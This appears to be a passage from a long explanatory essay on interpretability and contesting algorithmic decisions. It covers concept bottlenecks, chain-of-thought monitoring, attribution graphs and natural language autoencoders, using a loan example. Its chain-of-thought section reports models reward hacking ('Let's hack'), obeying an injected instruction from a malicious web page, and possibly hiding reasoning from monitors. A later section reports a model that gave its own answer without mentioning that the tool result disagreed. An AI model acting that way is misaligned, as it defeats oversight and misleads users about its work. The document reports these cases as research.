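Another approach is to build a network that first scores an image for concepts people have chosen, then computes its output from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as f(g(x)), where x is the image, g produces the scores and f computes the output. To predict the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays, they used ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. To identify 200 species of bird, they used 112 concepts, such as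 wing colour. Somebody has to label the training images with the concepts, which can be expensive.

A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that score, and f will recalculate the severity. When Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing just two concept scores with a radiologist's values, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. But the radiologist can inspect only the second step in this way. The first step is still an ordinary neural network, so the radiologist can see that the model found a bone spur but not how it found it.

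The concept scores can also carry information that their names don't suggest. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both was always no, and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only these scores. It should have been right 50% of the time, by chance, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores were probabilities, and small differences between them reflected the shape of the digit, which helped the second network tell odd from even.

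Researchers call this leakage, and it can be worse if the two parts train together. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave the x-ray model only one concept at a time. Its errors were 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, while the radiologists' true values for the same concepts gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The model's concept score must have carried other information about the x-ray. When the researchers trained the second part separately on the true values, this advantage largely disappeared.

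*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that passing on only a yes or no for each concept also helps, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even yes/no answers can leak information if there are enough of them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage directly by shuffling the concept labels among the images, retraining the model, and checking whether it can still do the task. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. The paper's own model passed, while an earlier one, LF-CBM, leaked strongly.

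Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, opposes eliminating leakage because lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model restricted to them has to ignore useful information. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly. One that could also use 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3%, and people could still correct its concepts. He argues that a partial explanation is better than such a large loss of accuracy. Defenders of post-hoc methods make a similar argument, and it has the same weakness. If a lender used such a model, the reasons it gave an applicant might all be true and still omit the one that decided her case.

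### Too many terms, and the wrong ones

A readable model can also be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues built another additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had 4,456 terms, which is more graphs than anyone will study. They suggest sorting the terms by how much each contributes to a given patient's prediction, since fewer than 100 usually matter. For one high-risk patient, the top of the list showed 40 past hospital stays, 19 of them in the last year. Each number in the list is exact, but a doctor who reads only the first six terms is relying on a summary of the model.

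Rudin has a similar answer for large sets of rules. A lender might have hundreds of rules for refusing a loan but need to show an applicant only one that applies to her, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of overdue accounts. That rule is a true and sufficient reason for the refusal, but if a second rule also applies, addressing the first won't get her the loan.

Even a short formula can be wrong. A parole score from 1928 added points for being a "recent immigrant", which people could see without an explanation method. This made the score easier to challenge, but not fair or accurate. Caruana and colleagues warn that their graphs describe correlations, and that retraining with a feature added or removed would change some of the other graphs. Correcting a concept in a model doesn't establish causation either. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling may help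 a model predict arthritis even if making a knee swell would not cause arthritis.

Language models are a harder problem because no short rule list can read a letter and reply to it. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, says that Rudin's advice dates from a time when developers could still choose between a readable model and a black box, and that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". He proposes giving the language model a smaller role. In a claim for benefits, it would extract facts such as income and residency from the documents, and a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities) would work out whether the claimant was eligible. The claimant could then challenge a particular step. But the language model would still have to extract the facts correctly, and Leonelli considers the translation from text to variables the most uncertain part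 of the design.

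## The case for following a language model's own steps

A lender might use a language model to read an applicant's letters and bank statements and decide whether to approve a loan. SHAP or LIME could estimate which words most affected the decision, but neither could show what the model did with them. Some researchers think a fuller explanation is possible because people can partly observe a language model's steps, both in the chain of thought it writes before answering and in the activity inside its network.

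### How writing helps a model compute

Suppose the lender gives a language model the rules of Model A and asks for a decision. The model might add up the refused applicant's points in writing, reach 60, and then write "refuse". Each token in this chain of thought becomes part of the input for the next token, so once the total is written, the model can compare 60 with the limit without adding up the points again.

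Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers and so can do only a limited amount of work per token. The calculation for each token can use results from earlier tokens, but only in layers after the ones that produced them. A result from a late layer therefore can't return to the first layer unless the model writes it down.

If each layer of a four-layer network can do one step of a calculation, and each step needs the result of the one before, a single pass can complete only the first four steps of a ten-step problem. But if the model writes down the fourth result, a second pass can start from it and reach the eighth step, and a third pass can finish the problem.

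Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) build on this limit in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They argue that on hard enough tasks transformers "must use chain of thought as a form of working memory", and that people can by default understand that chain of thought. The first claim follows from how transformers work. The second depends on training, because a network could in principle use words with private meanings, but it learns from so much human writing that it tends to use them as people do.

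If both claims hold, a chain of thought has an advantage over any post-hoc explanation, because the model can't solve hard problems without it. The lender could delete a SHAP chart without changing any decisions.

It is difficult to measure how much a model benefits from writing out its reasoning, because it may do so even when asked only for the answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent this. The most accurate of the 36 models it tested scored 2.7 points higher with chain of thought than when asked for a direct answer, but 16 points higher than when forced to give one.

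### When the text should be informative

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between tasks where a model needs to write out its reasoning and tasks where it only tends to. Model A's rules are so simple that a large language model could probably apply them in one pass. The language model's written steps might describe the real calculation, or they might be a plausible account that the decision did not depend on. The argument that the model needs those steps would be stronger if it had to work through three years of bank statements, with each estimate depending on the last.

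Even the tendency can be useful. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, but they typically reward only the final answer. Training therefore puts less pressure on the reasoning to look good than on the answer, and the reasoning can contain things that training discourages in answers. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after reading a malicious web page. A lender might similarly discover that its model refused an applicant because it misread a date, or because of her name.

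This advantage could disappear. If developers reward chains of thought for being short or inoffensive, the text may become a worse guide to how the model reaches its answers. Rewarding only the answers is also risky, because the same weights produce both the answers and the chains of thought, and because long training of this kind might lead the model away from ordinary English. Some researchers are also developing networks that do their extended reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words. And a future model might learn to hide its reasoning if it can tell that people are monitoring it.

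Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how informative a model's chain of thought is, publish the results and consider them when training and releasing models. They take no position on whether users should see the chain of thought, since showing it could push developers to make it look harmless. They accept that it is incomplete even under good conditions, and recommend monitoring it alongside other safety methods.

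At its best, a chain of thought would show the refused applicant, in words and in order, the intermediate conclusions that led to the decision, so she could point to the first one that was wrong. But it would not show how the network produced each conclusion. If the model wrote that her income was unstable, the reasons for that judgement might be spread over a single pass through the network, and someone would have to examine the network's internal computations to find them.

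### Features and sparse autoencoders

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token it processes, and each layer reads and adds to that list. Attention layers move information between the lists for different tokens, and other layers, called MLPs, process each list separately. The numbers inside the network at a given moment are called its activations.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network spreads each concept over many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, with activations of (1, 0) for a late payment, (0, 1) for high debt and (1, 1) for fraud. Each pattern has a single meaning even though each neuron is active for two of the concepts.

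A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for such patterns. It converts the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the few that remain. Researchers train it to minimise

(error in the rebuilt activations)² + λ × (total activity of the features)

For the pattern (1, 1), the second term favours one active feature (fraud) over two (late payment and high debt). That guess is usually right if late payments and high debt rarely occur together, but it would be wrong about the refused applicant, who has both and has not committed fraud.

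The features come unlabeled, so researchers name each one by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and checking which words it makes the model more likely to produce.

### How to build an attribution graph

A list of active features describes the network at one point, but it doesn't show how one feature leads to another. To trace those connections, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can take the layer's place. In the paper's version, each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one.

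Substituting these features for all the MLP layers produces a replacement model whose parts people can label. The team's best replacement for a small 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. This is too inaccurate to explain individual outputs, so for each prompt the team adds corrections, called error nodes, for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others. The corrected model matches the original's output exactly on that prompt but, like any second model, might reach it by a different mechanism.

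An attribution graph is a map of this corrected model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. A line from node s to node t has the value

(activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

A feature's contribution to the next feature is its activity times the weight between them, so an activity of 2 and a weight of 3 give a contribution of 6. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the contributions to a feature add up to its total input. These contributions are attributions, as in SHAP, but they also cover the steps between the input and the output.

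Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of lines. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and lines that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines, so researchers group features with related meanings by hand. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they test it by suppressing or activating a group of features in that model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

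### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

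The graph suggested that the model reached "Austin" both by way of Texas and by a shortcut. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that make the model more likely to name a capital, and together with the Texas features these led to "Austin". The shortcut led from Dallas to "Austin" without the Texas step.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. For a more specific test, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

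The swap is good evidence that the Texas step helped cause the answer. SHAP could not have found this step, because SHAP divides credit among the words of the prompt and "Texas" isn't one of them. The word doesn't appear in the output either, so a reader of the full transcript could only have guessed that the model used it.

A graph can also help distinguish two ways of computing the same answer, such as the stored table and the formula that could both produce Model A's scores. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". Some features estimated the total at around 92, while others computed the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing those for the 9 gave 91, though by the same logic it should have given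 92, so the graph was probably missing something.

If graphs like these worked for every prompt, a lender could trace the causes from an applicant's file to the word "refuse" and see whether a feature for her neighbourhood or nationality was among them. At present they often don't. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from the successes. The original graphs also showed what information the model moved between tokens, but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain this. Outside researchers can make their own graphs for models with downloadable weights, using software from Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

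### Translating activations into English

Reading an attribution graph takes training, but the main new method of 2026 produces ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, writes a short description of the activations from one point in the model. The second, the reconstructor, uses only that description to reconstruct the activations. A good reconstruction suggests that the description preserved much of the information.

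At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received activations as input. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on summaries of the text that the model was reading, written by another Claude model. After that, they reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, with a penalty that helps keep the text readable. They measure success with

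1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activations)

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The summaries alone scored 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

One test used a rhyme that Lindsey and colleagues had already studied. Its first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". Features for that word were active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had already chosen a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the same point in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations,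 and the researchers added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

The descriptions can also suggest explanations that nobody had thought of. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before the reply began, as though the model had classed the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. An activation oracle, a version of the model trained to answer questions about activations, would have been less likely to help. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that someone has to know what to ask it. The question may also give it enough of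 a hint to guess a plausible answer.

Natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details, such as a quotation that isn't in the text. Their training rewards reconstruction, which can succeed even if the description misstates what the activations represent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* develops this objection. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by rewarding true ones briefly at the end of training, but found that longer training can make the descriptions less useful for some kinds of audit. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method also uses hundreds of tokens for each set of activations, too many to cover every word of a long transcript.

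*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a method that needs less computation, called the Jacobian lens. It turns a model's activations into a ranked list of words. To build the lens, researchers measure how a tiny change in the activations at each layer affects what the model is likely to write, now or later, and average this effect over a thousand prompts. They can then apply the average effect to any new activations to rank the words.

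For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for the middle layers included "spider". Swapping the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the intended answer on 54% to 70% of 50 similar prompts, depending on the model. When Claude Opus 4.5 was asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, then 42, then 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers, before the model had written anything. A model can therefore do a calculation with three dependent steps in one pass, and a chain of thought would be optional for a problem of that size.

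The lens mostly finds concepts that fit into a single token, and a word on its list may have played no part in the output. In one experiment the model read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared on the list whatever the task. When the researchers asked for a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it continued in Spanish despite the swap. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which the company commissioned, adds that the lens can identify the values a network is using but reveals little about how it computes them.

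Researchers can learn more by combining methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and rigged the calculation tool it was supposed to use to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still processing the question and later outweighed the features for the tool's result. The user got the right answer but would have had good reason to think it came from the tool.

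## The case for testing and justifying decisions instead

Even if researchers could trace every step from the refused applicant's file to the word "refuse", she still wouldn't know whether the decision was right. Some lawyers and philosophers therefore think research on explanation has focused on the wrong question. They want the lender to test how often its model is right, give the applicant reasons she can dispute, and reverse the refusal if she shows it was a mistake.

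### Explaining a score and justifying a refusal

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) distinguishes explaining a score from justifying a decision. An explanation describes how the model arrived at the score, while a justification argues for the decision from the facts of the case and the rules that apply to it. The distinction comes from the philosophy of science, which separates how a scientist arrived at a hypothesis from the grounds for accepting it.

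Judges already have to justify their rulings with reasons based on the law and the evidence, but nobody expects them to describe the brain activity behind a ruling, even though their intuitions and biases may have affected it. Górski compares a credit score to expert testimony. Polish courts rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but they can't justify a ruling just by noting that an expert has settled the matter. He thinks a bank that relies on a score should likewise have to do more than report it.

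Suppose Model A's scores are percentages, so a score of 60 means an estimated 60% chance of default. SHAP would attribute 25 points of the refused applicant's score to her late payment and 25 to her debt. A justification might instead state that she missed a payment in March and has high debt, that 60% of the lender's past borrowers with both problems defaulted, that nothing in her application sets her apart from them, and that the lender refuses anyone with a 30% or higher risk of default. She could dispute any of these claims without knowing what a Shapley value is. Górski reports that lawyers who saw the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP were unsure what to make of it, because they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument.

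But a justification can be sound and still hide what decided the case. If the model had refused her because of her neighbourhood, a bank employee could still write a persuasive letter about her debts. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules because the models sometimes invent facts. That would make persuasive letters even easier to produce. So someone who suspects discrimination still needs to know what the model did. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) agrees with Górski that technical methods such as counterfactuals don't supply the justification that law requires, but accepts that they may help people audit a system.

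### Tested accuracy without a known mechanism

The lender's claim that 60% of similar borrowers defaulted is a test result, and people can check it without understanding the model. Medicine has long relied on this kind of evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood.

Plausible theories about mechanisms have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They stopped the trial early because these people were developing cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

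Some philosophers of medicine conclude that hospitals should treat an AI system much like a drug. Regulators would approve it for particular uses after trials had compared it with current practice, and hospitals would keep checking its accuracy. If a hospital chose a less accurate model because doctors could understand how it worked, some patients would go undiagnosed or have unnecessary tests. Critics have called this preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice", and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

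Supporters of testing also argue that the asthma rule correctly predicted who would die under the care hospitals provided, but that nobody had tested it for deciding who needed that care.

However, the usual kind of test would not have revealed the danger. The patients held back for testing had received the same care as the rest, so the model would have predicted their outcomes well. The researchers found the problem by reading the rule, whereas a trial in which the model decided whom to admit could have exposed it only by putting patients with asthma at risk.

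A lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Even with a well-tested model, it can't know whether the applicant herself would repay. If 60% of people with both marks default, the other 40% repay, and she may be one of them.

### What it means for a refusal to be wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) starts by distinguishing two things an applicant might want after being refused a loan. If she accepts that she is a bad risk, she wants to know how to become a better one, which researchers call recourse. If she thinks the lender has misjudged her, she wants to contest the refusal with evidence that will overturn it. Advice to pay off her debts is little use to her if she would have repaid the loan anyway.

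They call a decision normatively correct if it matches the fact the lender cares about, which is whether she would repay. The lender can't observe this in advance, so it accepts a certain amount of risk. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from the true probability for people with her features:

approve if P(default | her true features) < 30%; otherwise refuse

The actual decision depends on the model's estimate of that probability and on the data in the lender's file, and either could be wrong. Suppose that 60% of people with a late payment and high debt default. If the lender refuses 100 of them, all 100 refusals are epistemically correct, but refusing the 40 who would have repaid is normatively wrong. If the true rate were 25%, all 100 refusals would be epistemically wrong, because the lender would have broken its own rule.

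Freiesleben and his co-authors add two weaker kinds of error, which concern people similar to the applicant.

| What is wrong | What could show it |
|---|---|
| She would have repaid | Facts the model ignored |
| Her true risk is under the limit | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| The model makes a wrong decision about someone similar | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
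| The model gives someone similar a wrong probability | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

Nearly every model is wrong about somebody, so an error about a similar person is not enough to reverse the lender's decision to refuse her. All four tests check the lender's decision against the lender's own standards, so they cannot be used to argue that a 30% limit is too strict or that the data reflect past discrimination.

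### Why explanations fall short of proof

People often judge a decision by rules of thumb. For example, they expect very similar applicants to get the same decision, or a smaller loan to be easier to get than a larger one. Legal scholars have suggested that an explanation can reveal a mistake by conflicting with such a rule. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what such a conflict would prove if the rule were correct.

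A decision tree trained on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants refused one person who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the amount requested a positive weight, as if asking for more money improved the chance of approval. Both results look absurd. If the two requests deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake might be approving the larger request, in which case it was right to refuse the smaller one.

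Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%, but its model doubles every true chance below 50%. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused, while one with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52% and receives the loan. A counterfactual explanation would show that a small improvement would have changed the first applicant's result, but that applicant has no grounds for complaint, because the lender should have refused both.

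LIME can establish even less. Suppose that, above 50%, the same model's estimates fall as the true chance rises, so that an applicant with a true chance of 60% gets an estimate of 80%, and one with 65% gets 70%. LIME would correctly show that better applicants get lower estimates. The estimates are wrong, but the lender is right to approve everyone in this range because their true chances and their estimates are all above 50%.

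Anchors, a later method from LIME's creators, looks for conditions that nearly always produce the same decision, whatever the other inputs are. Model A, for example, always refuses applicants who have a late payment and high debt. If ten years in the same job were reason enough to approve someone, Model A would be wrong to refuse any of these applicants who had been in their job that long.

In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample for Anchors, the rule of thumb doesn't cover the applicant. If a correct rule did cover her, the refusal would plainly be wrong, but she wouldn't need Anchors to show this. She would already know that she met the rule and that the lender had refused her.

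The proofs cover only these three methods. Freiesleben and colleagues believe that other methods, including those that examine the inside of a network, would also be insufficient on their own, but they have not shown it.

### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues would accept evidence that equally good models disagree about the applicant. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so the same process can produce many models that are about equally accurate but treat some people differently. Suppose Models A and B were two of them. Both give the refused applicant 60, so she could not use them to show disagreement. But someone with only a late payment scores 20 under Model A and 35 under Model B, so he gets the loan only if the lender happens to use Model A.

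To measure such disagreement, the lender could train a random selection of models and calculate

min(share that approve him, share that refuse him)

If seven of ten models approve him and three refuse, the result is 0.3. At least three of them are wrong about him, whichever answer is right. Unless the lender has a good reason to prefer its own model, a refusal from one of the three therefore rests on an arbitrary choice of model. The result doesn't mean that the refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, since he may be a bad risk whom the other seven wrongly approved.

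The refused applicant has a much stronger case if her data are wrong. If she can prove that the late payment belongs to someone with the same name, her score should be 20, and the lender can't deny that she qualifies without doubting its own model. To make this case, she needs to see the data on her file and try the model with corrected values. A counterfactual that mentioned the late payment would also help, as Wachter and colleagues argued, but the lender would choose which change to tell her about. If she could query the model herself, she could test any entry she believed was wrong.

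She could also present facts that the model ignores. Perhaps she has a guarantor who will pay if she can't, and only 15% of borrowers with both marks and a guarantor default. The refusal was then correct given the two facts in the model, but wrong given everything the lender now knows. The argument for reconsidering is that if new evidence costs almost nothing to collect, a lender that makes the best use of it can't expect to do worse than without it. In practice the lender may have too few similar cases to calculate that 15%, and the outcome would then depend on her negotiation with a loan officer.

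Freiesleben and colleagues admit that this would be demanding, since lenders would have to train extra models, answer applicants' submissions and risk exposing trade secrets through repeated queries. But they argue that a right to contest decisions means little without such evidence, and that if a lender can't provide it, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision. They also assume that the lender wants to find its mistakes, and a lender that doesn't would have little reason to help.

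People who challenge algorithmic decisions in court may be more likely to succeed if they have access to evidence about the system. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal cases about such decisions in 19 countries. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least some access succeeded in 101 out of 109, while those without access succeeded in 1 out of 11. Settlements of $50,000 or more counted as successes. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and a single researcher did all the coding. People with strong cases may also find it easier to get evidence. Even with full access, all six cases against online platforms failed because US law shielded the companies from liability.

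### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

A loan officer is in a better position than an applicant to correct a model, because she sees many cases and may have the power to overrule it. Explanations that helped her spot the model's errors would be valuable even if they could not prove a decision wrong.

Experiments have cast doubt on whether explanations help people judge a model's output. In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported that people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes. The same year, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was right.

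On average, explanations now seem to improve performance only slightly. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given AI advice without explanations (7,706 participants). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still. The type of explanation (attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

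Average accuracy can also hide a harmful change in when people trust the system. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants saw either a prediction alone or a prediction with an explanation from a language model. Those who saw explanations had about the same accuracy but followed the AI system more often. An exploratory analysis found that much of this increase came from cases where the system was wrong. A fluent explanation of why an applicant is a bad risk could likewise make a loan officer more likely to accept a wrong prediction.

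Explanations seem more useful when people can learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI systems, comparing each human-AI team with the person or the system alone, whichever did better. Teams given explanations did 0.31 standard deviations worse if they never learned the right answers and 0.3 better if they learned the right answer after each case, although the uncertainty around the second figure included zero.

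Only 10 of the 74 studies included any such feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies may account for the result. If explanations need feedback to be useful, they are unlikely to help much in lending, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults and never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

Whether explanations help also depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment on spotting deceptive texts, which people are bad at without help, and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual reasoning problems benefited mainly from the AI system's prediction, and the kinds of support added to it did not differ significantly in their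 effects. Explanations can also help people decide when to leave a task to the system. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who received an explanation of a system's overall logic became better judges of their own ability, and so delegated more often and more effectively.

It may be better not to show people the system's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared giving people advice with explanations to a method in which people and the AI system judge each case independently and a tie-break settles disagreements. The data came from 16 experimental conditions with 1,423 people, including some from the study by Bansal and colleagues. The independent method was more accurate in 11 conditions, about equal in two and less accurate in three. For expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the AI system's advice brought no benefit, while independent judgement raised accuracy by three percentage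 points.

### Why accuracy may not be enough

Even if explanations add so little, the lender can't assume that choosing the most accurate model is enough. A model can be more accurate than the decisions people make with it, as Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. He describes an experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. The participants were right 55.5% of the time without its help and 53.9% with it, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the system.

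People can also rely on a system too much. In a study of 181 recruiters assessing job candidates, those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and put in less effort. Buijsman thinks good explanations could help with both problems by making it easier to check whether the system was right. He cites a few studies in which explanations designed to make checking easier reduced people's reliance on wrong answers.

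He accepts that common methods such as attributions and counterfactuals have done little to improve decisions. But people in these experiments were also no better at predicting what the system would do next, so he concludes that the explanations had not made them understand it. If so, the disappointing results are evidence against current methods and don't show whether real understanding would help. He may be right, but then the case for explanation rests partly on methods that don't yet exist.

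Buijsman next argues that errors people discover later can be hard to diagnose from outputs alone. An engineer can guess why Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, since the two look alike, but subtler mistakes are harder to explain this way. Likewise, a refused applicant may accept every fact on her file but want to dispute the reasoning that connects them, which she can't do without knowing that reasoning. This qualifies the case Freiesleben and colleagues make, because two of their three kinds of evidence concern facts, and the third, disagreement between models, shows that something may be wrong but not what it is.

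People might also reasonably object to a secret procedure that gives them no say in decisions that shape their lives, even if it made no more mistakes than an open one. A loan applicant who knows the reasons for a lender's decisions can plan around them, argue her case, and hold the lender to account for mistakes. The philosophers Buijsman cites connect these abilities with autonomy, the right to speak up for oneself, and the legitimacy of the lender's power over her. Publishing the system's purpose and error rates would help people object to the system as a whole, but it wouldn't tell the applicant why she was refused.

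Buijsman nevertheless thinks lenders can keep using opaque models. He argues that an organisation needs to explain its decision rather than the model's output, and can therefore arrange its work so that no adverse decision depends on that output. He describes a health insurer whose AI system automatically pays claims that score well and passes the rest to an employee, who assesses them without the system's help. An employee who rejects a claim can then give their own reasons. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and further tests followed if either flagged a scan.

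Under a similar arrangement, the lender would automatically approve everyone who scored below 30 and send the refused applicant's file to a loan officer, without the score. If the officer turned her down, the letter would give the officer's own reasons, which the applicant could dispute. But the score would still determine who gets a loan at once and who waits for a person to examine their finances. If the model sent too many people from one neighbourhood for review, the officers' letters would not show it. The officer would also know that the model had not approved the application, and might look harder for a reason to refuse.

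## Whether explanations made after training are true of the model

Models A and B both give the refused applicant a score of 60. If the baseline is a spotless applicant, who scores 10, SHAP and integrated gradients both attribute 25 points to her late payment and 25 to her high debt, whichever model is used. Suppose she now pays off the debt and applies again.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
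| Score with both marks | 60 | 60 |
| Attributed to late payment | 25 | 25 |
| Attributed to high debt | 25 | 25 |
| Score without the debt | 20 | 35 |
| New decision | Approve | Refuse |

The correct Shapley value is 25 for both models. Because the explanation is the same, she can't use it to work out whether paying off the debt would get her the loan.

An explanation can be true of a model in more than one sense. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their internal steps match too. LIME and SHAP work only from inputs and outputs, so they can't establish explanatory faithfulness. Most of the evidence against them concerns behavioural faithfulness, specifically whether people can use an explanation to predict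 what the model will do with a different input.

### How the baseline changes the answer

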